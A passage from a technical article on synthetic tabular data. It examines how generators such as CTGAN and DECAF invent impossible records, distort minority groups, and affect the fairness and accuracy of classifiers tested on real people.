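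The rules should come from knowledge of the subject rather than from a program that forbids combinations absent from the real table, because many of these may belong to people the sample missed. In the Korean survey, forbidding them would have excluded the combinations of 44% of the population. Even a rule that seems obvious can be wrong. The Adult income data contain one husband whose recorded sex is female, and a rule that all husbands are male would delete that record.

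### Female husbands and unmatched patients

*The ontological politics of synthetic data* (Lee, Hajisharif and Johnson, 2025) used GANs to copy the Adult data and examined what happened to unusual people. In one early copy, the number of countries of origin fell from 40 to 31. This fits the mode collapse described earlier and is unlikely to be chance. Even a perfect generator would miss a country with only one person in about 37% of copies of the same size, so losing nine countries by chance would typically require about 24 such countries. *Synthetic Data Blueprint (SDB)* (2025) reports a synthetic table that preserved rare occupations and countries, so such losses are avoidable.

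The real data had one woman recorded as a husband, while a separate copy made with CTGAN had 259. The copy also had 333 people recorded as both a spouse and single, and it had no widowed women working in technical support, though the real data did. Yet plots of age, income and sex together looked much the same for the copy and the real data. Lee and colleagues conclude that the copy might be suitable for research on those three attributes but not for general use.

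They call these errors intersectional hallucinations and argue that nobody can remove all of them. Synthetic data must differ from the original to protect privacy or add anything new, and removing every difference would recreate the original. Whoever makes the table must therefore decide which intersections have to be right, and that decision involves values as well as statistics.

The argument is convincing for rare combinations, whose counts will always vary, but weaker for the specific errors in the CTGAN copy. A perfect generator would also produce new records, but none would be both married and never married. If female husbands were as rare in the population as in the real table, a perfect copy of the same size would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of containing five or more, so the 259 found are a failure of the generator. *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population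 Synthesis* (2025) reports substantially fewer impossible combinations while still producing real ones that were missing from the sample. Publishers can therefore greatly reduce these errors, even if they cannot eliminate them.

In *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, Pilgram, El Emam and colleagues (2025) seem at first to show that invented records are far more common and nearly harmless. They used 12 large health datasets as populations, made 6,354 versions with different sets of columns, and trained seven generators on 10,000 records from each version. After grouping numerical values into ranges, they counted a synthetic record as a hallucination if no record in the population matched it exactly. The median hallucination rate was 99.1%.

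This rate mostly depends on how many columns the tables had. With enough columns, nearly everyone has a unique combination, so many of next year's real patients would also count as hallucinations. Lee and colleagues instead looked at combinations of two or three attributes, where a large change in frequency is much easier to interpret. Both studies use the word "hallucination", but a plausible patient who doesn't exist is different from an impossible one, such as someone who is both married and single.

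Pilgram and colleagues then tested whether tables with higher hallucination rates led to worse predictions for real patients. They found no effect for most generators. The largest clear effect was for CTGAN, where raising the hallucination rate from 0% to 100% would lower a classifier's AUROC by only about 0.02. They could test this on only about a fifth of the trained generators, those from datasets where the rate varied enough.

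Synthetic data still predicted less well than real data on Californian hospital records, where classifiers based on decision trees had a median AUROC of 0.81 after training on real data and 0.67 after training on synthetic data. But the hallucination rate explained little of the difference in predictive performance between synthetic tables. Pilgram and colleagues suggest that the invented combinations may mostly involve columns unrelated to the outcome, or values too rare to affect the predictions.

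A value too rare to affect overall predictions may still matter to the people who have it. Pilgram and colleagues did not report results by demographic group, and overall accuracy can hide a complete failure for a small group. When the lender in the loan example loses the link between job and repayment in group B and refuses all its members, overall accuracy falls only from 80% to 77.6%. Pilgram and colleagues recommend checking for impossible records, such as women with prostate cancer, because doctors and researchers will not trust a table that contains them.

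### How many attributes to combine

Lee and colleagues ask where the checking should stop, since an analyst who has checked combinations of three attributes could go on to four and five. The number of real people in each combination sets a practical limit. Even if the analyst draws enough synthetic tables to know the generator's average count exactly, the real count remains uncertain by about 10% with 400 people, 20% with 100 and 40% with 25. An analyst can therefore detect the loss of a quarter of a combination's members when it has about 100 real people, but with 25 the loss would have to be nearly half.

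If each combination needs at least 100 people, a table of 10,000 can be split by six yes-or-no attributes, provided every split is even. Group B, with 1,000 people, can be split by three, and a group of 100 can't be split at all. Real attributes rarely divide people evenly, so some combinations fall below 100 after far fewer splits. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) divides patients into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity. In a table of 10,000, those groups would average 312 people each, and adding two yes-or-no diagnoses would reduce the average to 78.

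Groups of the same size can also have too few people per combination at different depths. Sen and colleagues show that a new column spreads a group over more combinations when the group's other attributes don't predict it. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people in ten combinations, and the analyst adds a column with four values. If the existing columns fully determine the new one in the first group, that group still has ten combinations, averaging 100 people each. If the new column is unrelated to the others in the second group, that group may have 40 combinations, averaging 25 people each. A single depth limit for the whole table would therefore be too strict for one group or too loose for the other.

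The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no columns have 9,120 combinations of three values, so testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about 456 false alarms even with a perfect generator. Choosing the important intersections before looking at the results reduces the number of tests, and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction can limit the share of false alarms among the differences those tests flag.

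Beyond that depth, the analyst can still check logical rules and test rare combinations together. One useful test is to compare the share of a group's synthetic records whose combination does not occur in the training data with the same share among real members of the group who were left out of the training data. In the Korean survey, nearly half of the people outside the training sample had a combination that was missing from it, so a good generator should produce new combinations at about that rate. A much lower rate in one group suggests that the generator is copying people or losing variety, and a much higher rate suggests that it is mixing up their attributes.

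## Testing decisions made from synthetic data

One way to test how real applicants fare when a lender learns its rule from a synthetic table is to train a classifier on the table and check its decisions about real people. This is a more direct test than counts and distances, which do not show those outcomes.

### Training on synthetic data and testing on real people

The test has five steps:

1. Set aside some real records as a test set before training the generator, with enough people from every group.
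2. Train the generator on the remaining real records and draw a synthetic table.
3. Train one classifier on those remaining real records and another of the same type on the synthetic table.
4. Score both classifiers on the test set, separately for each group.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with several newly trained generators, and with different test sets if possible.

The test records are set aside before the generator is trained because a generator trained on them may reproduce them, which would make the synthetic data look more useful than it is. Comparing a classifier trained on synthetic data with one trained on real data separates the disparate impact of generation from gaps between groups that already existed in the real records.

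Suppose the lender runs this test on the earlier synthetic table in which group B lost the link between job and repayment. Both classifiers use group and job, with the same approval threshold of one half. If the test set has the same proportions as the real loan table, the results are:

| Measure on real applicants | Trained on real data | Trained on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, everyone | 80% | 77.6% |
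| AUROC, everyone | 0.742 | 0.739 |
| Accuracy, group A | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy, group B | 80% | 56% |
| True positive rate, group B | 73% | 0% |
| Demographic parity gap | 40 points | 80 points |

The overall figures hardly change, although the second classifier refuses everyone in B.

The result also depends on the type of classifier. A logistic regression with one coefficient for group and one for job gives a job the same effect in both groups and estimates that effect mostly from A. Trained on the same damaged table, it gives B's job holders about a 75% chance of repaying and makes the same decisions as the classifier trained on real data. A decision tree could learn the false pattern and refuse everyone in B. Publishers rarely know which type users will choose, so they should test at least one simple and one flexible classifier.

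### Why synthetic test records hide errors

People who receive only the synthetic table often train on one part of it and test on the other, but both parts contain the same errors. In the loan example, this test correctly measures the classifier's accuracy in group B as 56%, but it also makes 56% look like the highest accuracy possible. Lending to everyone with a steady job would be the right decision for 80% of the real members of B but only 51.2% of the synthetic ones. A user would therefore conclude that B's applicants are hard to predict, and would have no reason to suspect the generator.

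A generator can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. Suppose all 400 of B's synthetic job holders repaid, along with 40 of the other 600. B's repayment rate would still be 44%, but the steady-job rule would now be right for 96% of B's synthetic members.

Van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023), in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, measured this problem with CTGAN on five datasets. On average, a classifier scored 0.841 on synthetic test records and 0.738 on real ones. The synthetic score was much too high for prostate cancer records (0.877 against 0.711), almost right for the Adult income data, and too low for Covid-19 records (0.832 against 0.912).

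Synthetic tests can also favour the wrong classifier. On the cancer records, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, came first of seven methods in the synthetic test and logistic regression came fourth. On real patients, logistic regression was best and XGBoost was fourth. Van Breugel and colleagues explain that complex classifiers can learn the generator's errors, which raises their scores on synthetic test data containing the same errors.

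Synthetic test records may still help when a group has very few real ones. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) compared synthetic test sets with small real ones for classifiers of chest CT scans, using a large real test set as the standard. The synthetic set estimated the classifier's bias more accurately for the smallest groups, but the small real set did better for groups with more patients. A large synthetic test set has little random error, so it is more accurate than a small real one if the generator's own errors for the group are small enough, but only real data can show whether they are. In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025), tests on synthetic images closely matched real results by sex but not fully by age.

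### Uncertainty in a small group's results

Suppose the test set has 120 real repayers from B, which requires about 270 applicants from the group. If a classifier approves 80% of these repayers, the standard error of its true positive rate is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 120) = 0.037

or about 3.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 73% to 87%. This is precise enough to reveal that a classifier refuses everyone, but a fall of five points could easily be chance. Halving the standard error would take 480 repayers.

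Comparing the two classifiers person by person gives a more precise result. Suppose the one trained on real data approves 96 of the 120 repayers and the one trained on synthetic data approves 84. If the two figures came from separate samples, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of 5.6 points and could be due to chance. But if both classifiers approve 76 of the repayers, they disagree about only 28, and the standard error falls to 4.3 points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

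Results also vary between generator runs. If one run in ten loses B's link between job and repayment, B's true positive rate might be 73% in nine runs and zero in the other, for an average of about 65%. The publisher should therefore report the spread and the worst run as well as the average, and should test the table that it releases. Adding runs does not remove the uncertainty that comes from a small test set.

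### Smaller gaps from worse classifiers

Gupta, Bhatt and Pandey (2021), in *Transitioning from Real to Synthetic data*, trained random forests on the Adult income data and on synthetic copies of it, leaving out the sex column. They then counted how many people in the test set each classifier predicted to have a high income. The generators included CopulaGAN, another GAN for tables, and PATE-GAN, run with a privacy budget of ε = 2.

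| Training data | Men (of 7,677) | Women (of 3,639) | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2,125 | 347 | 0.18 |
| CTGAN | 736 | 170 | 0.05 |
| CopulaGAN | 305 | 121 | 0.01 |
| PATE-GAN | 4,790 | 646 | 0.45 |
| *Actual high incomes* | 2,346 | 412 | 0.19 |

Gupta and colleagues concluded that CTGAN and CopulaGAN made the classifier fairer because the columns in their output were less correlated. But the gaps between the sexes narrowed largely because these classifiers missed most high earners. They predicted a high income for so few people of either sex that, even if every such prediction was correct, the CTGAN classifier found at most 31% of the men with high incomes and 41% of the women. For CopulaGAN, the limits are 13% and 29%.

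More recent work shows the same pattern. In one comparison from *FairFinGAN* (2026), which proposes a rival generator for financial data, training on CTGAN's output instead of real data cut the demographic parity gap from 0.027 to 0.002 and raised accuracy from 79% to 81%. However, balanced accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.51. This measure averages the accuracy for people with good outcomes and for people with bad ones, so a classifier that gives everyone the same answer scores 0.50.

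Golob and colleagues guard against this by comparing fairness only in trials where a classifier trained on the uncorrected synthetic table reaches an AUROC above 0.6. The filter is sensible, but publishers should apply it to each group separately. In the loan example, the classifier trained on synthetic data passes with an overall AUROC of 0.739, although its AUROC in group B is 0.50.

### GANs and VAEs on health records

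In *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*, Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026) compared five generators on two health tables. They held out 20% of the real records, ran each generator 150 times and trained three types of classifier. Some of the same researchers had developed one of the generators, BayesBoost. It fits a Bayesian network and produces extra records for people who are hard for a classifier to predict.

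The table gives results for random forests that predicted diabetes, using data on 1,879 patients.

| Training data | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.906 | 0.951 |
| BayesBoost | 0.882 | 0.947 |
| VAE | 0.840 | 0.900 |
| DECAF | 0.601 | 0.512 |
| CTGAN | 0.545 | 0.500 |
| CopulaGAN | 0.542 | 0.503 |

With data from the three GANs, the classifier did little better than guessing. With CTGAN, the accuracy of most classifiers still differed by no more than about 4% between ethnic groups, because they did about equally badly for every group. The comparison may understate what CTGAN can do, because Alattal and colleagues used default settings and converted categories to numbers before training, which may have disabled CTGAN's special treatment of rare categories.

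Equalised odds was measured as a ratio between each group and Asian patients, the smallest group, with 1 meaning equal treatment. Random forests trained on real data had ratios between 0.97 and 1.01. Those trained on the VAE's data had ratios of 0.98 for white patients, 1.01 for African American patients and 0.84 for patients from other groups. BayesBoost had the best overall accuracy but was not the fairest generator by this measure, with a ratio of 1.21 for white patients.

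The VAE achieved this even though the sample of its diabetes records shown in the paper contained no Asian patients. A classifier trained without Asian patients has to apply patterns learned from other groups. This works if the same signs predict diabetes in every group, but it would fail for a group whose signs differ. A missing group is therefore a reason to test the decisions, but it does not prove that they will be unfair.

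The second table covered heart disease risk in 10,000 people. CTGAN did much better than on the first table, with an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.884 for the original data. BayesBoost reached 0.896, but its equalised-odds ratios were between 1.50 and 1.71 for Black patients and between 0.46 and 0.60 for the group labelled "Others". The VAE again stayed closest to the original ratios. These results are weaker evidence about real patients, because the "real" table was synthetic, derived from British primary care records. If a Bayesian network produced it, BayesBoost also had an advantage.

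*Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* (Liu, Deho and colleagues, 2025) compared five generators on three sets of student records. DECAF gave the best balance of privacy and fairness, but classifiers trained on its output were less accurate. Standard methods for correcting biased training data improved fairness more on synthetic records than on real ones. The smallest dataset had only 395 students, so a test on it could easily miss a moderate difference between groups.

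### Cases with little or no harm

Some synthetic tables barely lower AUROC for any group, as with the shared AIM model in Andrey and colleagues' survey experiment. In that experiment, AUROC usually fell more for Black people than for white people, but not with every generator. With a shared MST model, it fell most for white women, by 10.3 points.

*SynthCraft* (Callender, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers to predict whether Americans in a health survey had reported a heart attack. AUROC was 0.818 with real training data, 0.797 with synthetic data from CTGAN and 0.781 with synthetic data from ADS-GAN, a GAN designed to make people harder to identify. The pattern was similar across age and ethnic groups. However, the classifiers were tested on the same real people whose records had trained the generators, and only 122 people had reported a heart attack. If the 305 Black participants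 reported heart attacks at the overall rate, about 13 of them would have done so. With 13 cases, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the test could not rule out a substantial drop in AUROC for this group.

The evidence from medical images is more favourable. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* reports an AUROC gap between racial groups of about 0.014 for models trained on synthetic X-rays, compared with 0.030 to 0.075 for models trained on real ones. The gap between age groups was about 0.017 with synthetic X-rays, which is within the range of 0.011 to 0.036 for real ones. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), pretraining on synthetic X-rays raised AUROC by 3.3% on one hospital collection, with little or no change in the gap between groups. Both results concern images, so they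 are weak evidence about GANs and VAEs for tabular data.

### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

Many users want to estimate a quantity, such as the share of group B with a steady job, rather than train a classifier. Standard formulas leave out the uncertainty in the generator, so their confidence intervals are too narrow.

If the generator is a simple statistical model that fits the data correctly, its estimate from n real people has a variance of σ²/n. Drawing m synthetic rows adds σ²/m. The total is σ²(1/m + 1/n), which gives

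corrected standard error = usual standard error × √(1 + m/n)

For the lender, B's job rate of 40% comes from 1,000 real people.

| Synthetic members of B | Usual standard error (points) | Corrected standard error (points) | Usual 95% intervals that contain the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 83% |
| 9,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 46% |
| 100,000 | 0.15 | 1.6 | 15% |

The usual interval becomes less reliable as the lender adds synthetic rows.

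Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues tested this correction in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (2023). They treated 45,222 records from the Adult dataset as the whole population, drew 200 samples of 5,000 and made a synthetic copy of each sample. With Synthpop, a program that fits a series of statistical models, the usual 95% intervals contained the true average age 83.5% of the time, and the corrected intervals contained it 95% of the time. With CTGAN, the figures were 12% and 13%.

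The correction fails for CTGAN because the estimates varied between runs about 16 times as much as the usual standard error implied. Training a deep generator balances errors across the whole table, which can leave a large error in any one estimate. Increasing a sample of real data from 50 to 5,000 normally cuts the standard error about tenfold, but in a simulation with CTGAN the standard error fell only about sixfold. Decruyenaere and colleagues did not report results by group, but small groups would probably have larger errors.

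Such errors can create false findings about minorities. In the real survey data used by Callender and colleagues, the odds of a heart attack were 1.59 times as high for Black participants as for Mexican Americans (95% interval 0.49 to 5.14), so the data did not establish a difference. In a synthetic copy from a diffusion model, the odds ratio was 5.27 (95% interval 1.50 to 18.46). A researcher with only that copy would report a large and statistically significant difference.

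Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models*, propose a way to correct estimates chosen in advance. To correct an average, the publisher estimates the generator's average from perhaps a million synthetic rows, then shifts every synthetic value by the difference between that average and the real one. If members of B earned 20,000 on average in the real data and 21,500 in the generator's output, the publisher would subtract 1,500 from each synthetic income in B. The corrected standard error should then work in large samples if the generator's remaining errors shrink fast enough. But this shift would not restore a lost relation between income and repayment, which needs a separate correction.

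Newer methods use real data to estimate how far synthetic rows can be trusted. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) estimates a generator's errors from earlier tasks that have both real and synthetic data. This method helps a small group only if the generator's errors for that group resemble those in the earlier tasks. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) calculates how many synthetic rows of a given weight an analyst can add to a small real sample before the intervals become unreliable.

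### Training several generators

Van Breugel and colleagues propose training the same type of generator several times on the same real data, each time from a different random start. The publisher releases one table from each generator and keeps the tables separate. Users train a classifier on each table and average the predicted probabilities.

Suppose the lender trains five generators and four of them lose B's link between job and repayment. The classifiers trained on those four tables give B's job holders a 44% chance of repaying, and the classifier trained on the fifth gives them 80%. The average is 51%, so the lender would still narrowly approve them. If all five generators lose the link, the average is 44% and the lender refuses everyone in B.

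In tests of CTGAN on six datasets, classifiers trained on one synthetic table had an average AUROC of 0.889 on real records, compared with 0.927 for classifiers trained on real data. Averaging the predictions of classifiers trained on separate synthetic tables raised the score to 0.920 with five tables and 0.929 with twenty, while training a single classifier on all twenty tables merged gave 0.912. On the Covid-19 data, the classifier trained on a single table did worse than the one trained on real data for most small categories of patient, while the twenty-table ensemble did better. However, the classifier trained on real data seems to have been a single network, and averaging many networks often improves predictions by itself, so a fairer comparison would also average several networks trained on the real data.

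Users who have no real records can train on some of the synthetic tables and test on the others. Over the five datasets in the earlier comparison, this method gave an average score of 0.724 with twenty tables, slightly below the real score of 0.738. It also ranked all seven classifiers for the cancer data correctly. Disagreement between the tables is also a warning. If B's true positive rate is 73% on some tables and near zero on others, at least some of the generators have misrepresented the group.

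Training several generators takes more computation, and under differential privacy they must share one privacy budget, so each of five generators gets only a fifth of it. Statisticians' rules for combining estimates from several synthetic tables also do not readily apply to deep generators. Averaging does not remove an error that every run shares. If CTGAN drops Black women over 75 in every run, they will be missing from all twenty tables, and only a test on real people's data can reveal the mistake.

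## Adding minority records and correcting bias during generation

When a classifier trained on synthetic data treats a small group badly, the publisher of the data can add synthetic records from that group or change the relationships in the table. Added records should give the group more weight without changing its characteristics. Changing the relationships, for example so that the minority and majority groups repay loans at the same rate, deliberately makes the table differ from the real data.

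### Generating extra records for a group

Conditional sampling trains one generator on everyone's records and then requests records with a particular label, such as "group = B", but it can impose the majority's patterns on the group. Separate training fits a generator to the group's own records, which gives it far fewer records to learn from. Kenfack, Arapov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Fairness of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, found that GANs could favour some groups during training. They proposed conditioning on the group, or combining several GANs, so that all groups appear at equal rates.

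Kulynych and colleagues object that a generator trained only on the original table adds no new information about a group. It adds none to the table as a whole, but a generator trained on both groups can apply information from the majority to the minority. For example, suppose a small group has only 25 job holders, and 80% of the majority's job holders repay. A repayment rate estimated from 25 people has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. If the generator gives the group the majority's rate instead, its error equals the true difference between the groups. Using the majority's rate is therefore better only if the groups differ by less than about 8 points. With 400 job holders, that threshold falls to 2 points. However, 25 records are too few to show whether the difference is below 8 points.

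A classifier trained on everybody can use the same pattern without synthetic records. The lender can also make group B count for more by including each of its records nine times, which has the same effect on the training loss as giving each one a weight of nine. Synthetic records are worth generating only if they do better than copies or weights, so comparing them only with the unbalanced table is not enough.

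### Marchesi and colleagues' hospital patients

Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness*, report one of the clearest gains for a minority. They built CA-GAN, a conditional Wasserstein GAN for measurements taken over time, and trained it on Black and white intensive-care patients together. One dataset had 4,192 sepsis patients, 461 of them Black. They added about seven synthetic Black patients for every real one, so that the dataset had as many Black patients as white. A random forest then predicted whether a patient's last blood lactate reading would be above a clinical threshold, and they tested it on real patients who were not in the generator's training data.

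| AUROC for | Real records only | With synthetic Black patients added |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 0.569 | 0.620 |
| White patients | 0.652 | 0.643 |
| Everyone | 0.611 | 0.629 |

The gap fell from 0.083 to 0.025, and the change was statistically significant (p = 0.024). Most of the reduction came from better predictions for Black patients, although the classifier was still not very good for either group.

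The study compared CA-GAN with SMOTE and an earlier Wasserstein GAN only on the quality of their records. On a second dataset, of patients with low blood pressure, the typical divergence between real and synthetic columns was 0.006 for CA-GAN, 0.027 for the earlier GAN and 0.034 for SMOTE. On the sepsis data, CA-GAN and SMOTE both had a divergence of 0.023. SMOTE's records were also very close to those of real patients, as expected from interpolation. Marchesi and colleagues did not include SMOTE, repeated records or weights in the lactate test, so the test does not show that a GAN was needed.

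In another experiment, they deleted 80% of the women from the sepsis data, trained CA-GAN on the rest, and used a neural network to forecast women's later measurements. The network's median error across measurements was 4.78 after training on the reduced real data, 3.29 with all the real data, 3.19 with synthetic data, and 2.87 with real and synthetic data together. The synthetic records therefore seemed to make up fully for the deleted ones.

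With the reduced data, the forecasts of blood sodium were off by 32.7 on average, compared with 3.7 with all the real data. Sodium normally stays between about 135 and 145 millimoles per litre, so forecasting the average for everybody would have been far more accurate. The network trained on the reduced data had apparently not even learned the average level. A less impressive explanation may therefore be that it had too few rows or training steps, in which case repeating the real women's records might have helped as well.

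### MedEqualizer's small intersections

*MedEqualizer* adds synthetic patients to small intersections of sex, race and age in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital. It brings any intersection with fewer than 150 patients up to 150. CTGAN generates the synthetic patients by conditional sampling, while medGAN and HealthGAN, which cannot take a condition, are trained separately on each small intersection. Two filters then remove poor records. The first rejects any synthetic patient outside a boundary drawn around most real patients. The second rejects a whole batch if a logistic regression can tell it from real records of the same intersection.

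The researchers then retrained each GAN on the enlarged dataset and used log disparity to compare each group's share of the output with its share of the original hospital records. The table shows the number of attribute combinations that were furthest from their real shares.

| Generator | Highly under-represented, before → after | Highly over-represented, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| medGAN | 25 → 12 | 17 → 14 |
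| HealthGAN | 24 → 13 | 26 → 15 |
| CTGAN | 21 → 16 | 32 → 26 |

The shares improved for all three GANs, though in groups this small, some of the errors before and after would occur by chance. The improvement also depends on two errors offsetting each other. If an intersection has 50 real patients and the method adds 100, a perfect generator trained on the enlarged table would produce three times as many of these patients as it should. The final share is right only if the GAN loses about two thirds of them. A publisher who switched to a better generator would have to add fewer records.

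Even when the shares are right, a GAN trained on a few dozen patients can learn little about how their attributes are related. The boundary filter is based on all patients, so it may reject the members of a small group who differ most from the majority. *MedEqualizer* did not train any downstream classifier, so it is unknown whether predictions for these patients improved.

### Comparisons with simpler balancing

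There is little evidence that deep generators are better than simpler methods for balancing tabular data. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (2024) compared CTGAN, TVAE, a statistical copula, decision trees and a version of SMOTE for mixed numerical and categorical columns. In one test on data about real people, AUROC after balancing ranged from 0.65 to 0.70 across these methods, compared with 0.68 for the original data. The demographic parity gap ranged from 0.019 to 0.067, compared with 0.058 originally. Balancing could narrow the gap or slightly widen it, depending on the generator and on what was balanced.

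Adding synthetic records to only one group creates a further risk. If most of B's records are synthetic and all of A's are real, a classifier can use any flaw in the synthetic records to identify members of B. Real B applicants don't have the flaw, so what the classifier learned from it doesn't apply to them. *From Fake to Real*, a study of images, avoids this by training first on balanced synthetic data and then on real data alone. It reports accuracy for the worst-off group up to 20% higher than with earlier methods. For a table, the lender could similarly train first on synthetic records for both groups and then on the real applicants.

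### Why fair data need not give fair decisions

Suppose the publisher of the loan table now changes the relationships in the data. In the real data, 20% of group B applicants without steady jobs repay. The publisher raises this to 60% and changes nothing else. In group B, 320 people with steady jobs and 360 without now repay, or 680 out of 1,000. Both groups now repay at 68%, so the table no longer shows a gap.

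A lender trains a classifier whose only input is whether an applicant has a steady job. In the edited table, 80% of job holders repay. Among people without jobs, 360 of 1,800 in A and 360 of 600 in B repay, which is 30% overall. The classifier therefore approves job holders and refuses everyone else, as before. Among real applicants, 80% of A and 40% of B still get loans.

If the classifier also uses group membership as an input, it approves everyone in B, because even those without jobs have an estimated 60% chance of repaying. The gap is now 20 points in B's favour. If the original figures were correct, 480 of the 600 additional borrowers will default.

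*Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models* (Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in experiments with TabFairGAN, a GAN trained with a fairness penalty. The synthetic tables had a small gap in outcomes between groups, but classifiers trained on them still treated real people unequally. This held for most strengths of the penalty. The synthetic data were themselves unfair when the penalty was weak, and when it was very strong the generator collapsed to the most common outcome, leaving classifiers no other outcome to assign.

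### Fairness penalties in GANs

FairGAN was an early attempt to solve this problem. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2018), in *FairGAN*, point out that assigning the group column at random makes a table look fair but leaves the other columns as clues to the real group. Their generator receives a group label and produces the other columns, including the outcome. One discriminator compares the complete records with real ones. A second tries to guess the group from the generated columns, and the generator learns to prevent this:

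objective = realism + λ × difficulty of guessing the group

If the second discriminator can guess a person's group no better than chance, group membership is unrelated to the other columns in the synthetic table. Xu, Yuan and colleagues report that in their experiment, classifiers trained on such data were fair and accurate when tested on real people's records.

The loan example shows that this condition is not enough in general. Suppose the generator gives steady jobs to 76% of each group, and 80% of job holders and 20% of others repay. Nobody can guess the group from these columns, but the classifier still learns to lend to job holders. Real A applicants have steady jobs twice as often as real B applicants, so the 40-point gap returns when the lender uses the classifier.

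TabFairGAN is simpler and needs only one critic. Rajabi and Garibay (2021), in *TabFairGAN*, first train a Wasserstein GAN to produce realistic records. For the last part of training, they add a penalty to the generator's loss:

generator loss = −(average critic score) + λ × [P(good outcome | A) − P(good outcome | B)]

They trained decision trees on the output and compared their predictions between groups. The accuracy figures are for real test records.

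| Dataset and groups | Gap in real table | Gap in synthetic table | Gap in classifier's decisions | Accuracy, real → synthetic training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.195 | 0.009 | 0.082 | 81.6% → 77.3% |
| Bank, age | 0.126 | 0.001 | 0.060 | 87.9% → 85.4% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.258 | 0.009 | 0.208 | 90.3% → 86.0% |
| Law school, race | 0.302 | 0.024 | 0.153 | 85.4% → 84.7% |

The penalty nearly removed the gap from every table, but much of the gap remained in the decisions. On COMPAS, Rajabi and Garibay traced this to the column for recommended supervision level, which had a correlation of 0.757 with the risk score being predicted. This column had the same role as the job column in the loan table.

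The penalty can also overcorrect. It keeps falling after B overtakes A, so only the critic, which penalizes unrealistic records, limits the reversal. *FairFinGAN* reports tests in which TabFairGAN turned a 10-point racial gap in the Adult data into a 75-point gap in the opposite direction.

*FairFinGAN* replaces the penalty on outcomes with one on predictions. It trains a classifier on the real data, applies it to the generated records and penalises the absolute difference in its predictions between groups. Another version compares predictions among records with the same outcome, which corresponds to equalised odds. Both versions more directly target how a classifier treats each group, but they measure this on generated records instead of real people. In the loan example, the generator could satisfy the penalty by producing more B records with steady jobs, and a new classifier would still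 refuse real B applicants without steady jobs.

The results were uneven. For sex in the Adult data, the first version reduced the gap in the table from 0.199 to 0.137, while the equalised-odds version left it at 0.199. For race, the first version overshot to −0.653, while the equalised-odds version reached 0.004. On Dutch census data, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the first version's output had almost no gap, but its accuracy was 49%, compared with 82% for real data. Logistic regression lost less accuracy, falling from 82% to 76%, while its gap fell from 0.33 to 0.12. The paper describes cross-validation but no separate test on real people, so even the better results may not hold for them.

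### Removing causal paths with DECAF

DECAF starts from a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each column to the columns it directly affects. In the loan example, group affects employment and employment affects repayment. Van Breugel and colleagues give each column its own small network, which reads only the columns with arrows pointing to it. To remove an arrow during generation, the program feeds the later column's network a random value from the earlier column instead of the value in the record. The publisher can therefore remove different arrows to produce several versions of a table without retraining the GAN.

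van Breugel and colleagues define a synthetic table as fair only if the best classifier trained on it is fair when applied to the real population. Every column that this classifier uses must therefore be unrelated to the group among real people, apart from differences that the publisher considers legitimate. They offer three rules for choosing what to cut, and the loan table shows how much they differ.

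| Rule | What it removes in the loan example | Real applicants who get loans |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness through unawareness | Any direct effect of group on repayment (there is none) | 80% of A, 40% of B |
| Demographic parity | The effect of employment on repayment | 100% of both |
| Conditional fairness, with employment accepted as legitimate | Nothing | 80% of A, 40% of B |

The second rule produces equal decisions, but it removes the link between having a job and repaying, so every applicant appears to have a 65.6% chance of repaying. A lender with a threshold of 50% accepts all 10,000 people, and 3,440 of them default, compared with 1,520 of 7,600 borrowers under the steady-job rule. A lender with a threshold of 70% would refuse everybody, which also gives a gap of zero.

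DECAF's guarantee holds only if the graph is correct. If group also affected repayment through a column missing from the graph, DECAF could not cut that path. The guarantee also requires users to train the best possible classifier, and a poor one may pick up chance relationships in the synthetic table.

### The same cuts in ten generators

Golob and colleagues applied DECAF's three fairness rules to ten generators, including GANs, diffusion models, count-based methods and the foundation model TabPFN, in 2,640 runs on the Adult and COMPAS datasets. Changing only the random seed altered the results about as much as applying the fairness rules did. To separate the two effects, they compared each corrected run with an uncorrected one with the same data, generator, settings and seed.

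On average over the matched runs, the rules worked in every family of generators, although some effects were unclear. On COMPAS, for example, conditional fairness narrowed the gap by 0.035 with the GANs, but the 95% interval was ±0.038, so the true effect could be zero. A publisher who compares one corrected table with one uncorrected table could easily mistake a chance difference for an improvement.

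The table gives the demographic parity gap on real people in the Adult data, with AUROC in brackets.

| Generators | No correction | Conditional fairness | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on counts | 0.210 (0.794) | 0.125 (0.737) | 0.103 (0.640) |
| GANs | 0.164 (0.770) | 0.036 (0.612) | 0.018 (0.535) |
| Diffusion | 0.159 (0.805) | 0.039 (0.622) | 0.025 (0.493) |
| TabPFN | 0.200 (0.846) | 0.081 (0.655) | 0.056 (0.489) |

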